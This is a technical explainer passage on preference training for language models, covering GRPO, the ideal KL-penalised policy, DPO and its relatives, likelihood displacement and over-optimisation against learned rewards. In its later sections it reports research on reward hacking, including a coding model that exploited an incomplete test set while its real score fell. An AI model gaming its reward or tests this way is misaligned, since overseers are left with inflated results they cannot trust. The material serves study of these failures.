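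The ratios of individual tokens can become erratic in long answers. *Group sequence policy optimisation* (GSPO) replaces them with one ratio for the whole answer, averaged over its length, which also suits a reward given for the whole answer.

The original GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, this turns 0.475 into 1.29 and −0.425 into −1.15. The division enlarges small differences, which helps when a reward model scores all the usual answers close together, but it enlarges noise just as much. Chang and colleagues calculate that if one answer in a group of 16 beats 15 tied answers, its advantage is 3.75 whether it leads by 1.0 or by 0.1. In the search stage of Rufus-Air's training, where a judge model gave somewhat inconsistent scores, they compared two runs that differed only in this division. The run without it did better at every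 matched evaluation, answering 55.8% to 64.8% of held-out questions correctly, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the run with it. Scores from a preference model are also noisy, so the division may well hurt there too, but the experiment did not test this.

### The ideal solution

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, it is

Σ policy(y) × { r(y) − β ln[ policy(y) / reference(y) ] }

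The reward r(y) is the same as β ln e^(r(y)/β), so the two terms combine into

−β Σ policy(y) × ln{ policy(y) / [ reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ] }

The expression in square brackets does not sum to 1 over all the answers, so call its sum Z and divide by it. This gives a proper distribution,

ideal(y) = reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(policy ‖ ideal)

The policy does not affect the first term. The second term is zero when the policy equals the ideal distribution and negative otherwise, so the ideal distribution is the best possible policy. It gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference methods such as DPO start from the same formula.

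For the pupil's request at β = 1, A keeps its weight of 0.5, B's falls from 0.3 to 0.3 × e^(−0.4) = 0.201, and C's rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × e^(0.5) = 0.330. Dividing by their sum, 1.031, gives the second row of this table:

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
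| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.51 |

At each of these solutions, every answer has the same penalised reward. At β = 1, C's reward of 0.5 minus a penalty of 0.47 is 0.03, and B's reward of −0.4 plus a bonus of 0.43 is also 0.03. A's penalised reward is 0.03 too. No answer then has an advantage over another, so the updates stop changing the policy.

The raters preferred C to A in only 62% of comparisons, but at β = 0.1 the policy almost always gives C. Training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of C against A by 1.65, which is roughly the raters' own odds of 62 to 38. Training at β = 0.1 multiplies them by the tenth power of that factor, about 148. The objective rewards the policy for giving the higher-scoring answer as often as the penalty allows, not for matching the proportions in which people chose. This does not establish whether pupils are better off getting C so often.

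As β falls, the same gain in reward also requires a larger increase in KL divergence from the reference model. Going from the reference model to β = 0.4 raises the average reward by 0.25 and the divergence by 0.31 nats. Lowering β further to 0.1 raises the reward by another 0.26 and the divergence by another 1.19 nats.

Best-of-n comes close to this ideal. Best-of-4 gives the pupil an average reward of 0.29 at 0.52 nats. The ideal policy with the same KL, at β = 0.3, gives A 31%, B 5% and C 65%, for an average reward of 0.30. In a similar three-answer example, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the ideal policy produced quite different probabilities but almost the same win rate for a given KL. They also cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved a better trade-off than reinforcement learning. The main advantage of reinforcement learning is therefore that it builds the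 improvement into the model, so each request needs only one answer.

Real training only approximates the ideal solution. A language model cannot adjust each answer's probability separately, and developers normally stop training long before it converges. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the solution, because it rescales the reward differently for each prompt, which is much like using a different β for each one. Because the formula multiplies the reference probabilities, an answer that the reference model practically never gives will stay rare unless its reward is very high or β is very small.

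### A complete run: Rufus-Air

The last training stage of Amazon's Rufus-Air used GRPO with a learned reward, and Chang and colleagues published most of its settings. They added the stage because the model's answers had grown longer during fine-tuning and earlier reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked whether the final answer was harmful or incoherent.

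The reward came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was much less accurate on RM-Bench when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. A policy trained on its scores alone could therefore learn to pad its answers, so a length penalty was a sensible precaution. The penalty lowers the score of an overlong answer by an amount that grows linearly with length, but only if the original score is positive. This rule is slightly awkward because the zero point is arbitrary, yet it can determine which of two overlong answers with nearly equal scores is penalized.

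The team considered prompts from three public preference datasets and scored the answers that came with them:

| Dataset | Usable pairs | Mean score, preferred answer | Mean score, rejected answer | Mean tokens, preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

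Training on all 112,052 Anthropic prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. Chang and colleagues then removed every prompt whose recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, and trained the final model on the remaining 75,815. They don't say how large the damage was or exactly why the filter helped. Training used only the prompts, so the recorded answers could not have caused the damage directly, but prompts with bad answers may have been faulty themselves.

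HelpSteer3 has more varied tasks, but the reward model could not score answers to them reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex constraints or tool use were also unsuitable because the reward model could not score their answers reliably.

At each iteration, the policy wrote five answers to each of 768 prompts, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per answer, and the program made two updates at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. Training used eight machines with eight GPUs each, and a ninth machine ran the reward model. Amazon released the model from iteration 29, after the policy had seen about 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the set. Chang and colleagues do not state a KL coefficient for this stage, an important omission for anyone trying to reproduce it.

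The stage raised the win rates on hard general prompts and creative writing, while scores on the team's tests of other abilities changed by at most 1.3 points. One mathematics score fell from 85.0 to 83.75, another did not change, and an instruction-following score rose from 80.0 to 80.7. Rufus-Air's 53.0% win rate on creative writing was still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer had trained from the same pretrained model.

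Claude Sonnet 4 judged the win rates, so the gains are not just higher scores from the reward model used in training. However, the team monitored the reward on the same test prompts during the run, and no people compared the answers. The results show that a short final stage can improve general answers without much measurable damage elsewhere. They do not show how much the filter, the length penalty and the early stop each contributed.

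### Choosing the settings

No value of β suits every reward model, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. In Amazon's three datasets, the preferred answer scored 4 to 7 points higher than the rejected one on average. For a 5-point gap, β = 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. In the pupil example, β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of C over A by the same factor. Developers should therefore measure how far apart the scores of the policy's own answers are before choosing β, then try several values and compare the resulting policies at the same KL divergence.

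Some recent runs use little or no KL penalty when a program can check the answers. Amazon set the penalty's coefficient to zero for reasoning and to 0.001 for its search stage, where the policy's output grew steadily more random without the penalty. These settings are a poor guide for preference training, where the reward is less reliable when the policy is far from the reference model.

Amazon's experience suggests that, when choosing the prompt mix, the reward model's ability to judge the answers matters more than the variety of tasks. Developers can check this ability by running the earlier accuracy tests separately for each kind of prompt. They can also drop prompts whose answers all receive nearly the same score, because the policy learns little from them and, when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, they may mostly add noise.

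The number of samples per prompt determines which answers the policy can learn about. For the pupil's request, 33% of groups of five samples contain no C, compared with 3% of groups of 16. But more samples per prompt mean fewer prompts for the same amount of compute. Amazon used five samples per prompt in this stage and between 16 and 64 in its other reinforcement learning stages. A likely reason is that the policy learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when every answer in a group fails, whereas a learned reward nearly always gives different answers different scores.

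Developers cannot rely on the training reward to decide when to stop. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. That reward came from a program's checks, so this can happen even without a learned reward. Developers should save the policy regularly and compare the saved versions using a judge or a group of people who had no part in the reward. They should also track answer length, KL divergence and abilities that the prompts do not cover.

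Those comparisons need enough data. Verma found that the ranking of models changed when a test grew from 36 examples to 500, and Chang and colleagues found that repeated runs of one mathematics test on the same model differed by 4.6 points. A developer who always keeps the highest-scoring version from a small test will often choose one that came first by luck. Best-of-n can reveal a problem with the reward model earlier. If people don't prefer the reward model's choice from 16 samples to an ordinary answer, there is little reason to train a policy against that reward model.

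## Training directly on preference pairs

A developer can also train the policy directly on a set of comparisons, without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to do this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), with a loss much like the one for fitting a reward model. DPO was not the first method of this kind. Lambert thinks its main effect was to let many more people experiment with preference training, because it uses less compute and is easier to get working than reinforcement learning.

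### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) and divides by Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β ln[ ideal(y) / reference(y) ] + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. For a winner w and a loser l, the β ln Z terms cancel:

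r(w) − r(l) = β ln[ ideal(w) / reference(w) ] − β ln[ ideal(l) / reference(l) ]

Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss:

L = −ln σ( β ln[ policy(w) / reference(w) ] − β ln[ policy(l) / reference(l) ] )

We can check this with the pupil's request. In the ideal policy at β = 1, the log-ratio is 0.47 for the long correction, C, and −0.03 for the short one, A. The difference of 0.5 equals C's lead over A in the fitted scores. With unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution, DPO and reinforcement learning against the fitted reward model therefore lead to the same policy.

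PPO can require four large models in memory, whereas DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on stored answers. DPO doesn't give developers a separate reward model to score answers outside the data, though they can compute β times the log-ratio for any answer, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an implicit reward model. But ordinary DPO never samples new answers, so nothing corrects the policy if it starts writing bad ones.

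### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Suppose a rater prefers A to the false sentence, B, and β is 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Training then lowers A's log-ratio by 0.2 and B's by 1.2:

L = −ln σ( 0.1 × (−0.2 + 1.2) ) = −ln σ(0.1) = 0.644

The loss has improved although A has become less likely. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and in this example it can go only to C. If the rater had instead preferred C to A, the same changes in the log-ratios would produce the same loss but a much worse policy:

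| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After training on A over B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| After training on C over A | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

In the last row, a comparison between two correct answers has more than doubled the probability of the false one.

Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. On a single pair, it can happen only because a language model's answers share parameters. If training could adjust each answer separately, DPO would raise the winner's raw score and lower the loser's by the same amount. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trace displacement to pairs whose two answers the model represents in similar ways.

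A simplified case shows how. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers for that token. Suppose the lists are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the difference between their lists, (0, −1). The negative meaning the two words share cancels out in this difference. A step of that size lowers the score of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 1.

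Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to versions of "Yes". They also used DPO to try to make two instruction-tuned models refuse unsafe requests more often. The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had written all of these answers before training, so generating the pairs once from the model to be trained did not prevent the problem.

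Displacement can also be harmless, as when the probability moves to a paraphrase of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues think this often happens in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. The loss doesn't distinguish harmless displacement from harmful, so developers should plot the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately and read samples from the policy. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a run in which the preferred answer's probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout.

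### Repairs

The most effective fix in the refusal experiment was to remove pairs whose two answers were similar. Razin and colleagues measured similarity from the model's internal states, because counting differences in wording did not predict displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the problem returned when they kept more. Training on more varied answers with human labels also prevented it.

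Another fix is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. If this loss has weight λ, a fall of 0.2 in A's log-probability adds 0.2λ to the total loss. The DPO loss fell by only 0.049 in the example, so with any λ above about 0.25, the same change would increase the total loss. In the refusal experiment, adding this loss prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.

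Researchers are still proposing alternatives. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) changes the training procedure. Simply reweighting the pairs is less promising. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes WPO, which weights each pair according to the current policy, but WPO's loss still depends only on the gap between the two answers.

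### The main relatives

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) changes the shape of the loss. DPO's loss, like the reward model's, has no finite minimum for a pair with only one label. IPO sets a target for the gap between the two log-ratios, h:

L = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5 nats. If 60% of raters choose A over B, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1 nat for IPO and 4.1 for DPO. If all of them choose A, the best gap is 5 for IPO and infinite for DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO was motivated by a weakness in DPO. Removing the reward model also removes a source of regularisation, so a model trained with DPO can drift towards always giving one answer. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that, with one label per pair, IPO has the same target whether the preference is slight or strong. IPO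 also constrains only the gap, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with it too.

*Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO) uses single ratings instead of pairs. Each answer is labelled good or bad, and the loss depends on how far its log-ratio lies above or below a baseline. The method is named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and *MR-Align* (2025) notes that it can handle unequal numbers of good and bad labels, which matters because users complain far more often than they praise. In the tests reported in *KTO* (2024), the method matched or outperformed methods that use pairs.

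*Simple preference optimisation* (SimPO) does not use a reference model. Its reward is β times the answer's average log-probability per token, and the preferred answer's reward has to exceed the rejected answer's by a margin γ. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), this reward ranks answers in the same order as the model would favour them when generating text, which DPO's reward often fails to do. Dropping the reference model saves memory, though *SimPO* (2024) acknowledges that DPO could save as much by computing the reference probabilities separately. SimPO's β is not the weight of a KL penalty, so developers cannot reuse a value from DPO.

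*Online DPO* keeps DPO's loss but trains on new answers. *SAIL* (2026) describes a version by Guo and colleagues in which the current policy writes two answers and a language model picks the better one. Other versions use a reward model instead. Either way, developers give up much of DPO's simplicity.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

The original results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time after DPO and 57% after PPO. For dialogue, they could not get a public PPO model to beat the untuned one, so that comparison is weak evidence of how DPO compares with PPO at its best. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that when both methods used the same data, PPO scored higher on average, by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning,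 but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the choice of loss from the choice of data. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and trained separate models on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on real user requests, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them. Offline DPO used answers sampled before training, semi-online DPO updated the model that writes the answers every 10 steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. GPT-4o judged the last two columns:

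| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO. Since every method had the same source of rewards, most of the gap must come from generating fresh answers during training. Online DPO on user requests alone improved conversation but reduced the Math500 score to 35.0, while training on both kinds of prompt kept it at 57.3.

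*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 experiments on Qwen2.5 models, all run with identical software. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions, also an offline method, scored 54.4%. Li attributes much of the GSM8K gap to answer format. On harder mathematics problems, all the methods compared scored within 0.6 points of one another. Li trained only on mathematics and did not run reinforcement learning on the larger models.

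The same study compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, and found none significantly better. The leading one was 4.1 points ahead, but with only five runs per method, that could be chance, and smaller gains remain possible. SimPO was 11.5 points behind at 1.5 billion parameters but came first at 7 billion, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Li ran it with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the preferred response's average log-probability per token must be 5 nats higher than the rejected response's to meet the margin. *SimPO* reports better results in some settings with β = 10, where the same margin requires a difference of only 0.05 nats. Li's ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well SimPO performs when properly tuned.

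### Why fresh answers help

The bad policy in the pupil example, which gives B 69% of the time, shows one reason. Offline DPO would keep training on the stored pair, C over A, which doesn't include B. Online DPO would soon sample B, and the reward model would score it below both corrections, making it the rejected answer in the next pair. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a case of this. With a small β, offline DPO broke the strict format required for the model's output. GRPO kept to the format every time, even with β at zero, because any malformed answer immediately received a penalty.

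This explanation leaves a puzzle, because the reward model that labels the new answers was trained only on the old comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training should reach the same solution under ideal conditions. But when they trained small Pythia models to summarise, using the same comparisons, starting model and DPO settings for both methods, the online version did clearly better. It used a reward model to rank 25 new answers per prompt and trained on the best and worst. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, with no new human data.

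Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for online training's advantage over offline DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the advantage was not simply due to more training data. Both methods used the same kind of penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the penalty could not explain the gap either. The researchers favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and online training then searches for answers that satisfy it, whereas offline DPO has to learn how to write good answers from the same data. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. An ordinary reward model also predicted held-out choices better than DPO's implicit one.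 The evidence comes from a single task, and the advantage may be smaller where judging is as hard as writing.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that DPO can do better than reinforcement learning if the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences but the policy is not. Reinforcement learning has the advantage when only the policy is too limited.

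### Current use and choosing a method

Several recent open models use DPO alongside reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* describes offline DPO on pairs chosen to differ widely in quality, on the view that this difference matters more than how good either answer is. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the size of Olmo 3's DPO data as about 260,000 pairs. Mistral trained its Ministral 3 instruct models with online DPO and, according to *Ministral 3* (2026), also used it as the last stage for the reasoning models, after reinforcement learning. It removed the reasoning before the reward model scored each answer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter model had offline DPO after reinforcement learning, then online DPO with β = 0.1. For the online stage, the team used the prompts from Olmo 3's public dataset without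 the answers.

Offline DPO is a sensible choice for a team that has good comparisons but no reliable reward model, or that cannot afford to generate answers during training. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent on about 21,000 stored pairs and gives cost as the reason, since each of the agent's attempts is long and expensive. Both answers in a pair should resemble what the policy writes, and they should differ clearly in quality. If the data consists of ratings of individual answers, KTO can use them without constructing pairs.

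A team with a trustworthy reward model, judge or checking program should usually generate new answers during training. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly enough in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests that a team can choose between them on practical grounds. Online DPO saves memory by training on only two answers per prompt, and the semi-online version can generate many answers in parallel between updates. The semi-online version still needs careful tuning, because updating the answering model only every 100 steps worked for mathematics but was unstable for open-ended requests.

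## Over-optimisation against a learned reward

Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and the direct methods all push the policy towards answers that raters seemed to prefer, and raters do not always prefer the best answer. To see what this does in the pupil example, suppose that the short correction, A, has a true quality of 1, the long correction, C, has 0.3, and the false sentence, B, has −1. The raters were right to put B last but wrong about C, which beat A in 62% of comparisons and so has the highest learned reward. The table repeats the ideal policy at each β and adds its average true quality:

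| β | A | B | C | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table. True quality rises at first because probability is mainly moving away from B, the worst answer on both measures. By β = 0.4, B has little probability left, and harder optimisation mostly moves probability from A to C. This raises the learned reward but lowers true quality, which peaks at a β of about 0.37. At β = 0.1 the policy is still slightly better than the reference model, so a developer who compared only those two would see an improvement and miss the decline from the peak.

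An imperfect reward does not always produce this curve. If C had been the best answer, quality would have risen throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Errors in the reward matter only when they favour the answers that training makes more common.

### The founding measurements

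*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure the effect systematically. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the team used scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated them as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and recorded the gold reward of the policy's answers.

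The gold reward rose and then fell, along a different curve for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. (This b is unrelated to β.) Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = 2. The gold reward therefore peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt. The whole gain would disappear at 16 nats, but that would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so compute usually limits best-of-n before then.

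Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so the peak's position is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7 nats if b is 0.5 and about 20 nats if b is 0.4. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They also varied the conditions:

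- Larger reward models gave a higher peak. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size and only b fell.
- Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, whatever their size. Above that, more data helped. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold reward, whereas four times as much data did.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between its learned and gold rewards was also almost the same. The team tried only these two sizes.
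- A KL penalty raised the learned reward for a given KL divergence without improving the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

Performance under reinforcement learning peaked and then declined at a far higher KL divergence than under best-of-n. A KL limit in nats that works for one method therefore does not indicate a suitable limit for the other.

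The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model, which shares its architecture and much of its training with the models under test. They may therefore share errors that the gold reward cannot reveal. The experiment also treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so it leaves out over-optimisation that comes from faults in the raters' choices, as in the pupil example. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this omission.

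### Direct methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, each at seven values of β. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

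With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest could reach a higher KL divergence first. IPO declined least, which fits its purpose of limiting the gap between the two answers. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

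Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was a useful warning sign of over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between that accuracy and the win rate among models of the same size.

They trace the problem to the answers that the comparisons leave out. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss is then lowest when the log-ratios of A and B are equal. If the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a policy that keeps those probabilities minimises the loss. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92, which almost always gives an answer that no rater has seen. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so training leaves much room for this kind of drift.

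### Newer models

The pattern has persisted with stronger models and other kinds of reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO to train Qwen3 policies to write stories. Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose between each policy's stories, and a 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold rating. The gold judge had learned from Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

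One policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing, reached a gold Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the best version's stories to the last version's about 85% of the time. By the time the first policy had fallen to 501, a second policy was ahead at 542, although its judge was the same Qwen3 model without any training as a judge. The second policy's best rating was lower than the first's, so training the judge did help, but only if the developer stopped training the policy in time.

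The more accurate judges often produced worse policies. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately, at every size, yet the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Partly trained reasoning judges could also give better results than fully trained ones. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to its usefulness in training, but it is less certain that immediate judges are better for training than reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and the gold judge also answered without reasoning, so its preferences may simply be closer to those of the immediate judges. A smaller follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

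Larger reward models generally helped, even when they were already larger than the policy, so a team with a small policy may still gain from a large reward model.

Rewards from a program can fail in the same way. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests. Its score on those tests rose to 0.86, but its score on the complete set peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The researchers had deliberately left the tests open to exploitation, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about ordinary training, but the result does show that a checking program needs as much scrutiny as a learned reward. Yang and colleagues saw a milder version of this failure with rubrics.

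### Why quality falls

Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Several mechanisms can cause over-optimisation, and they need different remedies.

The mildest is *selection on noise*. Suppose that each learned score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better, because half of its lead is luck. In general, the expected true share of the lead is

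variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Choosing higher scores still yields better answers, only less efficiently. Noise of this kind can therefore explain a disappointing gain, but not a fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *answers unlike the training data*. A reward model may have learned a pattern that held for every answer the raters saw, such as that more explanation is better. The policy can take that pattern far beyond any answer in the data, to a point where it no longer holds. A related problem is a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Good answers may often cite a source because careful writers do so, but learning to add citations does not make a policy careful.

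*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. A reward model reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, so a valid proof and an invented one can receive the same score. If invented proofs are easier to write, training will tend to produce them. This idea is useful for organising the evidence, but the survey does not test it.

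The third mechanism concerns rare, extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may give no protection if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows. Suppose that one of the original model's answers in t² scores above t. A policy that gives such answers with probability 10/t raises its average reward by at least 10. If t is one million, it gives one such answer in 100,000, and the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Its other answers are unchanged, so the reward rises and the penalty stays very small without any improvement in quality.

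With a light-tailed error, such as one where only one answer in eᵗ scores above t, the same gain of 10 requires about 10 nats however large t is. Kwa and colleagues show that when the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes work showing that optimisation keeps helping if true quality has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to quality's.

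The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 ordinary answers were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. These results are reassuring about the worst case, though the models are old and small. The favourable proof also assumes that a reward model's errors are unrelated to quality, which is probably untrue of real reward models.

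Best-of-n is safer here than reinforcement learning because it can only choose among answers that the reference model has written. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward under best-of-n grows only with a power of log n, so best-of-n avoids the most severe form of the problem. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the reward's tail for each prompt and uses the estimate to decide how aggressively to select.

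In the pupil example, the reward is wrong because the raters preferred the wrong answer. None of the mechanisms above is involved, since the scores fit the comparisons exactly, all three answers appear in the data, and no score is extreme. Several of the remedies below do not correct such mistaken preferences.

### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not fit a simple rule to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) provide such a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They start from the standard result that the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of roughly ln n nats from the original model, so even a perfect reward model could raise quality only by about σ√(2 × KL).

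The data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they provide no information about the quality of any others. If a fraction p of the answers are relevant to a given prompt, the most that any method can gain is

σ × √( 2 × min[ KL, ln(1 + 2pM) ] )

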